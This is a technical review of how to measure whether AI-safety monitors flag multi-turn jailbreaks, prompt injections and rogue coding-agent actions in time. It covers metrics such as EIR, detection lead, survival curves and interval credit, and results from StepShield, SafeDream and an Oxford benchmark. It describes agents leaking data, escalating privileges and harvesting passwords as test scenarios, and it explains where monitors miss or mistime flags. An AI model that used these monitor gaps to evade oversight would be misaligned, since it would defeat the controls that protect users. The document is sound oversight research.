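In a window score, opening the window one turn late removes only the flags on the true opening turn, and opening it one turn early adds only the flags on the turn before. The effect can still be large, because many flags often fall on these turns. Pramod and colleagues tried a grace period that opened the window four messages early. A turn in their trajectories typically takes about four messages (the request, the agent's announcement, the tool call and the result), so this resembles a one-turn shift in the label. The grace period raised the timely share of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points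 but didn't change their order. Since no timely share on these attacks exceeded 50 percent, a one-turn labelling error could account for much of a monitor's score.

The far end of a window can matter as well. Felicia and colleagues count a flag as timely if it comes on the divergence step or within the next three steps. On their larger test set, 59 percent of the detections by a monitor built on GPT-4.1-mini were timely, but only 48 percent came within two steps. If the labels were one step too early, another 11 percent of its detections would fall outside the window, though any flags on the step before the divergence would now count and offset some of the loss.

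A narrow window works much like an exact turn. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the median window for prompt injections is two messages long, so a one-turn error would miss it.

A consistent shift in the labels can also reverse a paper's main finding without changing the ranking of monitors. *SafeDream* measures how many turns before the compliance point a monitor raises its flag. Its own detector flagged 1.11 turns ahead on average when two of the three classifiers had to agree that the model had complied. When one classifier was enough, the detector was 1.53 turns behind, because the compliance point moved about 2.6 turns earlier in conversations that average about five turns. When all three had to agree, it was 1.54 turns ahead. The detector beat the four other systems in this check under every rule, so the ranking is more reliable than the claim that it detects attacks before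 the model complies.

### Harms with no single onset

The payload of the ten-turn attack arrives in five parts between turns 4 and 8, so choosing a single turn as the onset is partly a matter of convention. Under Gu and colleagues' definition, the last preventable step is turn 7, but they instruct their labelling model to find the earliest action that does something irreversible or delivers harmful content, which is turn 4. The two criteria give the same step when an agent leaks one file in one step, but different steps when the harm builds up gradually. Measuring the payload fraction avoids the choice but requires a label for every turn.

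Other trajectories contain several harms. In the password scheme, the agent has collected the staff's passwords by message 44, but a flag at message 67 still falls inside the harm window. That flag could protect the financial data, though it comes too late for the passwords. An evaluator could label each harm separately and score the monitor on each.

Some harmful trajectories have no onset. Claude Opus 5 found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 decomposition trajectories, about 9 percent, and Pramod and colleagues leave these out of their timing measures. Their rule that an unsent draft harms nobody is reasonable for a phishing email but harder to defend for working malware, which the user can copy from the conversation. Evaluators who drop such trajectories from the timely share also need to drop them from recall, or the early, timely and late shares will no longer add up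 to recall.

### Attacks that never reach sufficiency

Many attacks fail because the model refuses or the user gives up. Shen and colleagues define the sufficiency turn of these attacks as infinite, the same as for a harmless conversation, and their scoring formula counts a flag on any such conversation as a false positive. Their dataset avoids this problem because the search keeps only successful attacks, but a provider's real traffic would include failed ones.

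Suppose the user in the ten-turn attack gives up after turn 6, with 40 percent of the payload. The evidence onset is still turn 4 and the compliance point is still turn 6, but the goal onset, sufficiency turn and execution onset never occur. Monitor X's flag at turn 5 counts as a false positive if scored against the sufficiency turn, but as a timely detection if scored against the evidence onset. Grouping failed attacks separately, with their own flag rate, avoids treating an attacker as an innocent user.

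An infinite sufficiency turn means only that the user did not get enough before the recording ended, so statisticians would call the data censored. The same user could come back the next day, or open another account, and ask for the other 60 percent.

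## Counting turns to the first flag

The simplest timing score is the turn number of the first flag. In the ten-turn attack, monitors W, X, Y and Z score 2, 5, 7 and 10. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* uses this score as its target for early detection. By its standard, a better detector combines high accuracy with the lowest possible first-alert turn on jailbreak conversations.

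Counting turns to the first flag doesn't require labeling where harm begins, but the count depends on the attacker's pace as well as the monitor's speed. Suppose a monitor flags two attacks at turn 5. If harm begins at turn 4 in the first attack and turn 12 in the second, the monitor is one turn late in the first and seven turns early in the second, yet both score 5. A test set with more short attacks would also lower the average, even with the same monitor. A monitor that flags every conversation at turn 1 would get the best possible score.

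### The signed gap from onset

Subtracting the onset removes the attacker's pace from the score. If t* is the first flag and t_on is the labelled onset, the signed gap is

g = t* − t_on.

A negative gap means an early flag and a positive gap means a late one. With the onset at turn 4, the four monitors have gaps of −2, 1, 3 and 6.

Early and late flags cancel when an evaluator averages signed gaps. A monitor that flags half its attacks six turns early and the other half six turns late has a mean gap of 0, the same as a monitor that always flags at the onset. In an earlier version of StepShield, Felicia and colleagues prevented this by counting every negative gap as 0. But then monitor W looks perfect, and so does a monitor that flags everything at the first step. Publishing the whole distribution of gaps avoids both problems.

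Different papers may also measure gaps in different units. StepShield counts an agent's steps, SafeDream counts conversation turns (a user's message and the model's response), and Pramod and colleagues count single messages. A gap of 3 means three full exchanges in SafeDream but three messages in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark.

### Detection lead and the Early Intervention Rate

*SafeDream* measures the distance in the other direction. Its detection lead is

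Lead = c − t*,

where c is the compliance point, the first response that most of its classifiers label as harmful. A positive lead means that the flag came first. The same formula works with other landmarks. Over the sufficiency turn, turn 7, the leads of monitors W, X, Y and Z are 5, 2, 0 and −3. Over the compliance point, turn 6, each would be one turn shorter.

SafeDream's detector checks each turn after the user's message but before the model answers, so a flag with a lead of 0, on the compliance turn itself, can still stop the harmful response. The same flag is too late if the monitor checks only after the response is delivered.

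The Early Intervention Rate, or EIR, counts the flags that fall within a few steps of the onset. Felicia and colleagues take the divergence step, the agent's first rogue step, as the onset and allow k further steps, with k = 3 as the default. Over the rogue trajectories,

EIR_k = (number with 0 ≤ g ≤ k) / (number flagged at any step).

EIR is informative only with more than one detection, so we treat the four flags on the ten-turn attack as four detections by a single monitor. Two of them have gaps between 0 and 3, so the EIR is 2 out of 4.

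| Monitor | First flag | Signed gap from turn 4 | Lead over turn 7 | Counts towards EIR (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | −2 | 5 | No |
| X | 5 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Y | 7 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Z | 10 | 6 | −3 | No |

Monitor W has the longest lead but gets no credit under EIR. Lead is the better guide if every flag results in a block, while EIR is better for testing whether the monitor reacted to the violation.

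Published EIR figures may not be comparable. The earlier version of StepShield defined EIR as the share of all rogue trajectories flagged at or before the first rogue step. Under that definition, only monitor W earns credit, so the score is 1 out of 4.

Lead has no penalty for flagging too soon, so it means little without a false-positive rate. *SafetyDrift* (2026) reports both for a monitor that predicts when an agent will break a safety rule. The monitor gave 3.7 steps of warning, detected 94.7 percent of 38 violating runs and flagged 11.8 percent of 34 safe ones. It raises its flag when the agent enters a state of mild risk, which typically happens three to four steps before a violation, so the lead depends heavily on how the designers defined mild risk.

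### Why an average over detected attacks misleads

A missed attack has no first flag and therefore no gap. Averaging over only the attacks that the monitor flagged can make a better monitor look worse.

Two invented monitors, A and B, are tested on the same 100 attacks. Monitor A flags 50 of them at gap 0 and misses the rest. Monitor B flags the same 50 at gap 0, flags another 40 at gap 3 and misses 10.

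| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged at gap 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Flagged at gap 3 | 0 | 40 |
| Missed | 50 | 10 |
| Mean gap over flagged attacks | 0 | 1.33 |

Monitor B matches monitor A on every attack that A catches and also catches 40 that A misses. Its mean gap is still worse, at (50 × 0 + 40 × 3) / 90 = 1.33. A developer could reduce this mean by raising a monitor's threshold until it missed all the difficult attacks.

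A similar reversal appears in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which replays 48 recorded streams of agent tasks under attack to two monitors. One monitor raised an alarm in 31 streams, with a mean delay of 2.68 tasks. The other raised an alarm in only 25 but had a shorter mean delay of 2.36 tasks. Next to each mean, the paper reports the number of streams without an alarm, which was 17 for the first monitor and 23 for the second.

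EIR has the same weakness because it also divides by the number of detections. With a three-step window, monitors A and B both score 1.00. With a two-step window, monitor A still scores 1.00 and monitor B falls to 50 / 90, or 0.56.

### Putting missed attacks back into the score

One remedy is to multiply EIR by recall. The number of detections cancels:

EIR × recall = (timely / detected) × (detected / all harmful) = timely / all harmful.

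Felicia and colleagues call this product the joint rate. With a three-step window, it is 0.50 for monitor A and 0.90 for monitor B. With a two-step window, both score 0.50, which is fair because B's additional flags all come at gap 3. Catching an extra attack at any gap can't lower a monitor's joint rate, as long as its other flags stay where they were.

The joint rate still depends on the choice of window. A plot of cumulative detection avoids this by showing, for every gap, the share of all attacks that the monitor has flagged by then. Monitor A's curve is flat at 50 percent, while Monitor B's starts at 50 percent and rises to 90 at gap 3. Since B's curve is never below A's, B is at least as good for any deadline. If two curves cross, the choice between the monitors depends on how soon a flag must come to be useful.

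*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes curves of this kind for a rule-based conversation monitor. The monitor turns each exchange into yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user has asked for a harmful act and whether the assistant has given procedural detail. It flags a conversation when the facts match any of ten forbidden patterns, four covering a single turn and six spanning two adjacent turns. For each harmful conversation the monitor flagged, Li and colleagues divided the turn of the first flag by the length of the conversation. They then plotted the share of all harmful conversations flagged by each point in the conversation, so each curve ends at the monitor's recall. Recall was 98.4 percent on the Chinese part of the SafeDialBench benchmark, 96.9 percent on the English part and 90.7 percent on another benchmark, SafeMTData.

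The monitor with all ten patterns had flagged more attacks by the midpoint than the four single-turn patterns alone, and it stayed ahead to the end. An added pattern can only bring a first flag forward or leave it where it was, so the larger set could not have done worse on this plot. The false positive counts are better evidence that the two-turn patterns help, because on the three test sets those patterns added 25, 172 and 184 correct detections and only 1, 14 and 5 false alarms. The curves measure progress through the conversation instead of distance from the onset of harm, so they don't show how many flags came before it.

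### Missed attacks as censored observations

A third remedy is survival analysis, which statisticians developed for data such as the time from diagnosis to death. Some patients are still alive when a study ends, so their survival times are right-censored, which means researchers know only a lower limit. A missed attack is similar because the monitor had not flagged it when the recording stopped. Software testers have used the same idea for years. For example, *Magma* (2020), a benchmark for bug-finding programs, applies it to trials that run out of time before finding the bug.

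The standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Let n_j be the number of attacks still running and unflagged just before gap j, and let d_j be the number that the monitor first flags at gap j. The estimated share still unflagged after gap k is

Ŝ(k) = ∏ (1 − d_j / n_j), taken over all j ≤ k.

Each factor is the proportion of the remaining attacks that get past the monitor at that gap. An attack whose recording stops early counts in n_j only until the recording stops. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate how many turns a model stays safe, and treats dialogues still safe after ten turns as censored.

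The area under this curve up to a fixed horizon, called the restricted mean survival time, summarizes the curve in a single number. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports it for agents observed over 20 steps, as the average number of steps before an agent takes the action under study. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) adapts it to detection delay. Delay is measured from the true onset, the first flag is the event, and the censoring time is the length of recording left after the onset. Flags before the onset are measured separately as false alarms. The paper warns against dropping the censored cases, because this discards the time they are known to have gone without a flag. It also warns against treating the end of the recording as the event in these cases, which makes the delay look shorter than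 it was.

If every recording runs for the same time after the onset, taking the restricted mean is the same as counting each miss as a flag at the horizon. Suppose each of the 100 attacks lasts six turns after its onset. Monitor A then has a restricted mean of (50 × 0 + 50 × 6) / 100 = 3.0 turns, and monitor B now does better, with (50 × 0 + 40 × 3 + 10 × 6) / 100 = 1.8 turns.

The horizon determines how heavily a miss counts. The two monitors with 31 and 25 detections watched each stream for four tasks. Counting every miss as a delay of 4 gives both a mean of about 3.15 tasks, so the first monitor's extra detections offset its slower detections. Any heavier penalty for a miss would put the first monitor ahead.

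The Kaplan–Meier estimate can be too generous when recordings differ in length. Suppose a monitor watches ten attacks and flags four at gap 0. Two more end without a flag after gap 1. The monitor flags another two at gap 2, and the last two run to gap 4 without a flag. Four attacks remain just before gap 2, so

Ŝ(2) = (1 − 4/10) × (1 − 2/4) = 0.30.

The monitor flags an estimated 70 percent of attacks by gap 2, although it actually flagged only 60 percent. The extra 10 percentage points come from assuming that the two short attacks, had they continued, would have drawn flags at the same rate as the others. This assumption is reasonable if the recordings stopped for an unrelated reason, such as a limit on test length, but not if they stopped because the user had already got what they wanted, since the monitor then had no further chance to prevent the harm.

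*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) has a version of this problem with a detector of online influence campaigns. When the detector wrongly passes a campaign as harmless, the miss rate includes the error, but the survival estimate censors the case and excludes it from later steps. The paper therefore calls its survival figure descriptive and reports it beside the ordinary error rates. For attacks that ran to completion, the plain cumulative curve is safer because it keeps unflagged attacks in the denominator as misses.

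### What StepShield found

Felicia and colleagues built StepShield from a catalogue of 127 incident patterns in six categories, including data theft, privilege escalation and supply chain attacks. Each run shows a coding agent working for 3 to 20 steps. Each rogue run diverges at a random step other than the first or last, and has a clean partner with the same task.

The researchers mainly compare two kinds of monitor. StaticGuard searches each step for suspicious text patterns, such as a command that deletes files. LLMJudge asks a language model, by default GPT-4.1-mini, to assess each step along with the five before it. The main results come from 216 held-out runs based on task templates that the researchers had not used during development. LLMJudge had a recall of 0.954 and an EIR of 0.89, while StaticGuard had a recall of 0.861 and an EIR of 0.23. The table also includes two other language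 models used as LLMJudge. Its counts were calculated from the published rates, which imply 108 rogue runs and 108 clean ones.

| Monitor | Rogue runs flagged | Flagged within the window | EIR | EIR × recall | Clean runs flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMJudge, GPT-4.1-mini | 103 | 92 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 6 | 0.95 |
| LLMJudge, o4-mini | 95 | 92 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.94 |
| LLMJudge, Claude Opus 4 | 100 | 93 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 6 | 0.94 |
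| StaticGuard | 93 | 21 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 84 | 0.54 |

The first three rows show that EIR can be misleading on its own. GPT-4.1-mini has a much lower EIR than o4-mini, but both caught 92 of the 108 rogue runs in time. Its EIR is lower because it also flagged 11 rogue runs outside the window, compared with three for o4-mini. The real advantage of o4-mini is that it flagged only one clean run.

Felicia and colleagues argue that accuracy cannot reveal differences in timing. Monitors with equal accuracy can differ widely in timing, as in the ten-turn attack, but the held-out results contain no such pair. StaticGuard's accuracy is 0.54 and LLMJudge's is 0.95, so an evaluator would reject StaticGuard even without EIR. Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini have equal accuracy, but their joint rates differ by only one run in 108.

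On the held-out runs, StaticGuard's flags mostly come too early, with a mean signed gap of −5.0 steps. The 23 percent of its flags inside the window have gaps of 0 to 3, so the rest must average at least 6.5 steps before the violation. The paper calls StaticGuard's combination of high recall and low EIR the "Forensics Trap", which instead suggests flags that come too late to be useful for anything but an investigation. StaticGuard also flagged 84 of the 108 clean runs, which suggests that it was reacting to ordinary code. A monitor that flagged every run at its first step would have a mean gap of about −5.25 on runs generated as Felicia and colleagues describe. StaticGuard seems barely able to tell rogue runs from clean ones, and its recall of 0.861 comes mostly from how often it flags.

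Late flags are more common in the larger development set of 639 rogue runs and their clean partners. In that set, 26 percent of StaticGuard's detections came within three steps of the violation and 58 percent within ten, so nearly a third came four to ten steps late. LLMJudge's EIR was 0.59. The two monitors' accuracies, reported in the earlier version of the paper, were also much closer, at 0.56 for StaticGuard and 0.63 for LLMJudge. These results better support the claim that accuracy hides timing. However, Felicia and colleagues trust this set less because its clean runs came from the same templates they had used to develop the detection patterns. StaticGuard's false-positive rate was 18.6 percent on this set, against 77.8 percent on the held-out runs, and LLMJudge's was 36.4 percent against 5.6 percent.

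Run length also affects EIR. If the agent goes rogue within three steps of the end, no flag can be late, because the run finishes before the window closes. With lengths and divergence steps drawn as the paper describes, this happens in about 44 percent of rogue runs. A monitor that flagged every run at its very last step would therefore have an EIR of about 0.44, nearly twice StaticGuard's. The proportion of rogue runs in which no flag can be late is about 81 percent for runs of 3 to 8 steps but only 20 percent for runs of 15 to 20. On the development set, LLMJudge's EIR fell from 0.71 in the shorter group to 0.47 in the longer one. Felicia and colleagues take this to mean that long runs are harder, but the window would raise EIR in short runs even if they were no easier.

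In StepShield, a few steps of history seem to help a monitor flag on time, but the benefit of more is unclear because the paper's two versions report different results. In both versions, LLMJudge had an EIR of 0.52 when it saw only the current step and 0.59 with five earlier steps. With the full history, its EIR was 0.60 in the earlier version but 0.55 in the later one, where Felicia and colleagues attribute the drop to irrelevant early steps.

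The three security engineers who read 100 rogue runs did slightly better than any of the models, with a recall of 0.95, an EIR of 0.92 and a joint rate of 0.87. They saw only rogue runs, so their false-positive rate is unknown, and a reader who flags freely can do well on such a sample.

### What SafeDream found

SafeDream's detector reads the internal activations of the model it protects, Qwen2.5-7B, and converts them to a risk score at each turn. It uses a method called CUSUM to add up the evidence over the conversation, and raises a flag when the total is high enough. If the total is in an intermediate range, the detector simulates the next three turns, both with messages typical of attackers and with messages from harmless conversations. A large difference between the two simulations suggests that the model is close to complying with an attacker, and the detector raises a flag immediately.

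The comparison covers three sets of multi-turn jailbreaks and eight other systems. Five are guard models that judge each turn separately. The other three, Circuit Breaker, X-Boundary and TARS, retrain the protected model to resist attacks. For these, the retrained model's first refusal counts as its flag. The table gives each system's mean lead in turns, followed by its false-positive rate.

| System | XGuard-Train | SafeDialBench | SafeMTData |
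|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | −0.53 (22.4%) | −0.89 (17.7%) | −0.68 (19.4%) |
| R2-Guard | −0.59 (18.8%) | −0.64 (16.9%) | −0.41 (13.7%) |
| BingoGuard | −0.45 (17.6%) | −0.55 (13.2%) | −0.36 (17.8%) |
| GuardReasoner | −0.18 (14.7%) | −0.23 (13.7%) | −0.39 (13.9%) |
| SelfDefend | −0.07 (22.0%) | −0.18 (11.5%) | −0.35 (23.8%) |
| Circuit Breaker | 0.25 (9.4%) | 0.42 (7.1%) | 0.23 (8.4%) |
| X-Boundary | 0.33 (7.0%) | 0.37 (9.4%) | 0.28 (9.1%) |
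| TARS | 0.38 (5.9%) | 0.55 (5.7%) | 0.31 (4.2%) |
| SafeDream | 1.11 (7.9%) | 1.20 (6.6%) | 1.06 (8.0%) |

SafeDream has the longest lead on every set, from 1.06 to 1.20 turns. The retrained models are a fairer comparison than the guard models because they also act before the harmful response, while the guard models could flag only after it.

A more sensitive threshold can lengthen the lead but also cause more false alarms, and the evaluation does not hold false-positive rates equal. TARS has a lower rate than SafeDream on all three sets, so some of the difference in their leads may come from the threshold. Circuit Breaker's rate is closer to SafeDream's on two sets. On SafeDialBench, Circuit Breaker has a false-positive rate of 7.1 percent and a lead of 0.42 turns, compared with 6.6 percent and 1.20 turns for SafeDream. On SafeMTData, the rates are 8.4 percent for Circuit Breaker and 8.0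 percent for SafeDream, with leads of 0.23 and 1.06 turns. Extra false alarms can't explain SafeDream's longer lead on these two sets, because its false-positive rate is lower on both.

Removing CUSUM from the detector also gives a longer lead but more false alarms. On XGuard-Train, the lead rose from 1.11 to 1.49 turns and the false-positive rate rose from 7.9 to 13.8 percent. Removing the simulation worsened both, cutting the lead to 0.53 turns and raising the false-positive rate to 10.2 percent.

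SafeDream misses 8 to 11 percent of attacks, depending on the set, and its appendix does not explain how the mean accounts for them. The formula there sums c − t* over the attacks and divides by the total number of attacks, which suggests that every attack is included. But a missed attack has no t*, and the appendix gives no substitute value. The mean would differ depending on whether misses were left out, scored as 0, or scored as flags at the end of the conversation.

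Another number in the appendix suggests that at least some of the timing results leave out missed attacks. The "early warning rate", the fraction of attack conversations in which SafeDream flags earlier than a given rival, ranges from 93.9 to 99.3 percent. But SafeDream's recall is only 88.7 to 91.8 percent, and SafeDream can't be earlier on an attack it never flags. Unless the rate is a mistake, it must exclude some of the missed attacks.

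The leads and the early warning rates are also hard to reconcile. On SafeDialBench, SafeDream's mean lead is 0.65 turns longer than TARS's, and it reportedly flags earlier in 95.6 percent of attacks. Flags fall on whole turns, so an earlier flag comes at least one turn sooner. If both means covered the same attacks, SafeDream would have to flag about seven turns later than TARS on the remaining 4.4 percent, but SafeDialBench conversations average fewer than five turns, based on Li and colleagues' counts. Most likely, each system's mean covers only the attacks it detected.

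Even so, counting the misses would probably not change the ranking. If the published leads on XGuard-Train cover only detected attacks, and each miss counts as a lead of −3 turns, the average lead for SafeDream, which has a recall of 88.7 percent, would drop from 1.11 to 0.65 turns. TARS, with a recall of 85.4 percent, would drop from 0.38 to −0.11, and WildGuard, with 72.6 percent, from −0.53 to −1.21.

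## Checking whether the flag falls inside the harm window

Interval credit gives a monitor one point if its first flag on a harmful trajectory falls inside the harm window, and no points otherwise. Pramod and colleagues, who proposed it, open the window at the evidence onset E, where the agent first commits to something harmful in itself. They close it at the execution onset O_exec, where the agent carries out the overall aim:

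IC = 1 if E ≤ t* ≤ O_exec, and 0 otherwise.

The harm window of the ten-turn attack runs from turn 4 to turn 8. Monitors X and Y flag at turns 5 and 7, so each scores 1. Monitor W flags at turn 2 and monitor Z at turn 10, so each scores 0. Y flags two turns later than X but gets the same score, because the score doesn't depend on where in the window the flag falls.

A missed attack has an infinite t* and scores 0, so the average over all harmful trajectories is the fraction flagged inside the window. This is close to the joint rate (EIR times recall), except that the window closes when the agent carries out the aim, while EIR's window closes a fixed number of steps after the onset. A flag at turn 8 of the ten-turn attack would earn interval credit but fall outside EIR's three-step window.

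A deployer can afford only so many false alarms, so Pramod and colleagues look for the threshold with the highest average credit under a cap α on the false-positive rate:

maximise P(t*(θ) ∈ W | harmful) subject to P(t*(θ) < ∞ | harmless) ≤ α.

They set α at 10 percent. The table shows how the choice works for an invented monitor tested on 100 harmful trajectories.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Early | In the window | Late | Missed | Recall |
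|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 70 | 20 | 2 | 8 | 92% |
| 7 | 8% | 50 | 35 | 3 | 12 | 88% |
| 8 | 5% | 25 | 45 | 5 | 25 | 75% |
| 9 | 2% | 10 | 30 | 5 | 55 | 45% |

The cap rules out a threshold of 6. Of the remaining thresholds, 7 gives the best recall, at 88 percent, and 8 gives the best interval credit, at 0.45. Interval credit peaks at a stricter threshold than recall because holding back early flags raises the credit until the monitor misses too many attacks. When a paper reports the best value of each measure, the two values may come from different thresholds.

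### The Oxford benchmark

Pramod and colleagues, who work at Oxford, built a benchmark of 6,219 synthetic trajectories to test monitors this way.

| Set | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition attacks | 582 | 583 |
| Decomposition attacks with harmless requests mixed in | 582 | (uses the 583 above) |
| Prompt injections | 1,881 | 947 |
| Refusal twins | 0 | 1,644 |

The decomposition attacks start from the public dataset DecomposedHarm, which splits harmful tasks into three to thirteen innocuous requests. The dataset contains only the user's side, so the researchers had a language model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, write the agent's replies, its tool calls and the tools' results. For the second set, they inserted a harmless request into each gap between steps of the harmful task with a probability of one half.

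The prompt injection examples start from recorded runs in AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agents under attack. The researchers cut each run just after the agent read the injected instruction, or in some cases one step later, and had Gemma write three continuations. In two, the agent obeys the instruction and either finishes or abandons the user's task. In the third, which counts as harmless, the agent ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task.

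The 17 monitor configurations comprise 14 prompted language models and three set-ups of guard models. Six of the prompted monitors are enough to show the pattern:

- The single-message monitor reads the agent's current message and rates the action in it.
- The sequential monitor reads the whole conversation so far, after every message, and rates the intent of all the tasks together.
- The action-framed sequential monitor reads the same history but rates only the agent's current action.
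- The extract-and-evaluate monitor uses one model call to pick out suspicious quotes from the history and another to rate them.
- The zero-shot monitor reads the user's messages and the tool results, and estimates the probability that the aim is harmful.
- The action-framed zero-shot monitor also reads the agent's messages, and estimates the probability that its latest action is harmful.

The results below are for Gemma 4 as the monitor, with each measure at its best threshold under the 10 percent cap. A dash means no usable threshold met the cap.

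| Monitor | Decomposition: AUC | Recall | Interval credit | Injection: AUC | Recall | Interval credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.166 | 0.521 | – | – |
| Single-message | 0.904 | 0.784 | 0.334 | 0.921 | 0.815 | 0.624 |
| Action-framed sequential | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.433 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.949 |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.495 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.900 |
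| Zero-shot | 0.945 | 0.944 | 0.136 | 0.511 | – | – |
| Action-framed zero-shot | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.342 | 0.852 | 0.732 | 0.622 |

On decomposition attacks, the sequential monitor has the best AUC and recall of the six monitors but the second-worst interval credit. It flags about 96 percent of the attacks, but even at its best setting for timing, its first flag falls inside the harm window in only 17 percent of them.

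 The extract-and-evaluate monitor does best, but even its credit of 0.495 means that about half the attacks draw no timely flag.

The choice of test cases is unlikely to explain the gap between the two sequential monitors. When Pramod and colleagues resampled the trajectories, the 95 percent intervals were 0.144 to 0.188 for the sequential monitor and 0.404 to 0.464 for its action-framed version. Gemma also generated the trajectories, which might have given it an advantage in judging them, but Qwen3.6 27B showed a similar pattern with somewhat higher credit. Its best monitor, the action-framed zero-shot one, reached 0.538. Mixing harmless requests into the attacks changed Gemma's interval credit by only −0.05 to +0.03.

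On prompt injections, the action-framed sequential monitor's recall drops from 0.997 to 0.949 when flags must fall inside the harm window. That window is usually only two messages long, the agent's commitment and the tool call that follows, so the monitor is placing its flags precisely. The ordinary sequential monitor has no usable threshold because it gives the top score to 63 percent of the harmless trajectories.

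### Where the lost credit goes

Almost all the lost credit on decomposition attacks comes from early flags. The next table divides the attacks by where Gemma's first flag fell. Here each monitor has a single threshold, which Pramod and colleagues set in advance using 58 harmless trajectories excluded from the evaluation.

| Monitor | False-positive rate | Early | In the window | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
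| Extract-and-evaluate | 8.0% | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| Action-framed zero-shot | 8.2% | 58.7% | 34.2% | 0.3% | 6.8% |
| Single-message | 8.6% | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| Action-framed sequential | 13.0% | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Sequential | 8.0% | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| Zero-shot | 10.3% | 90.6% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 5.6% |

No monitor flagged more than 2 percent of the attacks late. The sequential monitor flagged 88.8 percent of them early, and many of those flags came just one message before the window. This monitor judges every message, including the user's, but the window can open only on a message from the agent. In the password scheme, the user asks the agent to send the fake IT notice at message 24, and the agent commits to sending it at message 25. A flag at message 24 gets no credit, even though a block there would stop the notice just as well.

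To measure this effect, Pramod and colleagues kept only the sequential monitor's scores on the agent's messages. This moved many of its first flags one message later. At the best threshold for timing, its interval credit rose from 0.166 to 0.410, close to the action-framed version's 0.433. Most of the difference between the two monitors therefore comes from which messages they judge, and they need the same cadence for a fair comparison on interval credit.

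A grace period is another way to handle near misses. It opens the window g messages before the evidence onset, so a first flag from E − g to O_exec earns credit. The table gives interval credit on decomposition attacks at the best threshold for each grace period.

| Monitor | No grace | 1 message | 4 messages | 16 messages | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract-and-evaluate | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.633 | 0.857 | 0.932 |
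| Action-framed sequential | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.577 | 0.828 | 0.943 |
| Action-framed zero-shot | 0.342 | 0.342 | 0.541 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Single-message | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.483 | 0.701 | 0.784 |
| Sequential | 0.166 | 0.387 | 0.438 | 0.760 | 0.956 |

A grace period of one message raises only the sequential monitor's score, because the other four monitors judge only the agent's messages. Four messages raise every monitor's score, by the 0.14 to 0.27 mentioned earlier, without changing their order. With 16 messages, every monitor's score is much closer to its recall, but the harmful trajectories average only 30 messages in the plain set and 42 in the mixed one. A grace period that long covers so much of the trajectory that the score is a poor measure of timing.

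Many of the remaining early flags fall on real preparation for harm. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 flags that came more than one message early, seven from each of three monitors. Eighteen were on preparatory steps, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for a target's credentials. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late. One had no connection to harm and came on the first message, when the agent read the user's own mailbox. The sample is small, but it suggests that early flags occur more often because the monitors and labels place the start of harm at different points than because the monitors flag at random.

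### Setting the threshold in advance

The best-threshold results also depend on information that a deployer lacks, because finding the threshold with the highest interval credit requires knowing where the harm windows are in the test attacks. Pramod and colleagues therefore tried a rule that uses only harmless trajectories. It takes the highest score from each one and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of those scores, so the monitor flags about 10 percent of harmless trajectories.

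They repeated this with 500 random splits of the harmless trajectories into calibration and evaluation sets. On decomposition attacks, interval credit was on average 0.124 lower than at the best threshold for Gemma and 0.118 lower for Qwen3.6. Recall hardly changed. On injections, the loss in interval credit was less than 0.01.

The invented monitor at the start of this section shows why credit falls while recall doesn't. A rule that accepts as many false positives as allowed sets the threshold at 7, which gives the best recall but an interval credit of 0.35 instead of 0.45. A deployer with labelled attacks could tune the threshold for timing and recover some of the lost credit, if future attacks resembled the labelled ones.

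The rule also changes the ranking. Averaged over the 500 divisions, the action-framed sequential monitor scored 0.260, behind the single-message monitor at 0.327. The extract-and-evaluate monitor stayed ahead of both, at 0.359. With thresholds chosen for timing, the sequential monitor beat the single-message monitor, 0.433 to 0.334. A monitor that reads the history can catch more attacks, but at a sensitive threshold it also flags preparation before the window opens.

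### Success or false alarm?

Interval credit counts monitor W's flag at turn 2 as a failure, although blocking at that point would keep the whole payload from the user. Researchers disagree about whether such a flag should get credit.

Some scoring rules count early flags as successes. Pramod and colleagues describe DecomposedHarm's own evaluation as accepting any flag at or before the request that makes the harmful goal achievable, so a flag on the first request of an attack gets full credit.

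*AERIC* (2026) trains a monitor to anticipate harm within a single answer. The monitor reads a language model's internal activations as the model writes, and one of its three components learns to predict that harmful text is about to begin. If harm begins at token o, the training label at token t is 1 when 0 ≤ o − t ≤ H, where H is a fixed horizon, so this component learns to flag harm at its onset or up to H tokens before it. With a threshold set to trigger on at most 10 percent of safe calibration examples, the monitor triggered within 64 tokens on 47 to 74 percent of harmful requests, depending on the model and the test set. It withheld an average of 24 to 42 answer tokens. That average includes harmless tokens, so it doesn't measure how much harm the monitor prevented.

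*HRGuard* (2026), a gate against relationship manipulation in conversations, also presents early intervention as an advantage. With most of the models tested, the gate triggers mainly at turn 2. However, the main experiments give the gate the correct labels for attacker and victim. A deployed monitor would have to work out from the opening turns who is manipulating whom, which is the hard part of flagging early.

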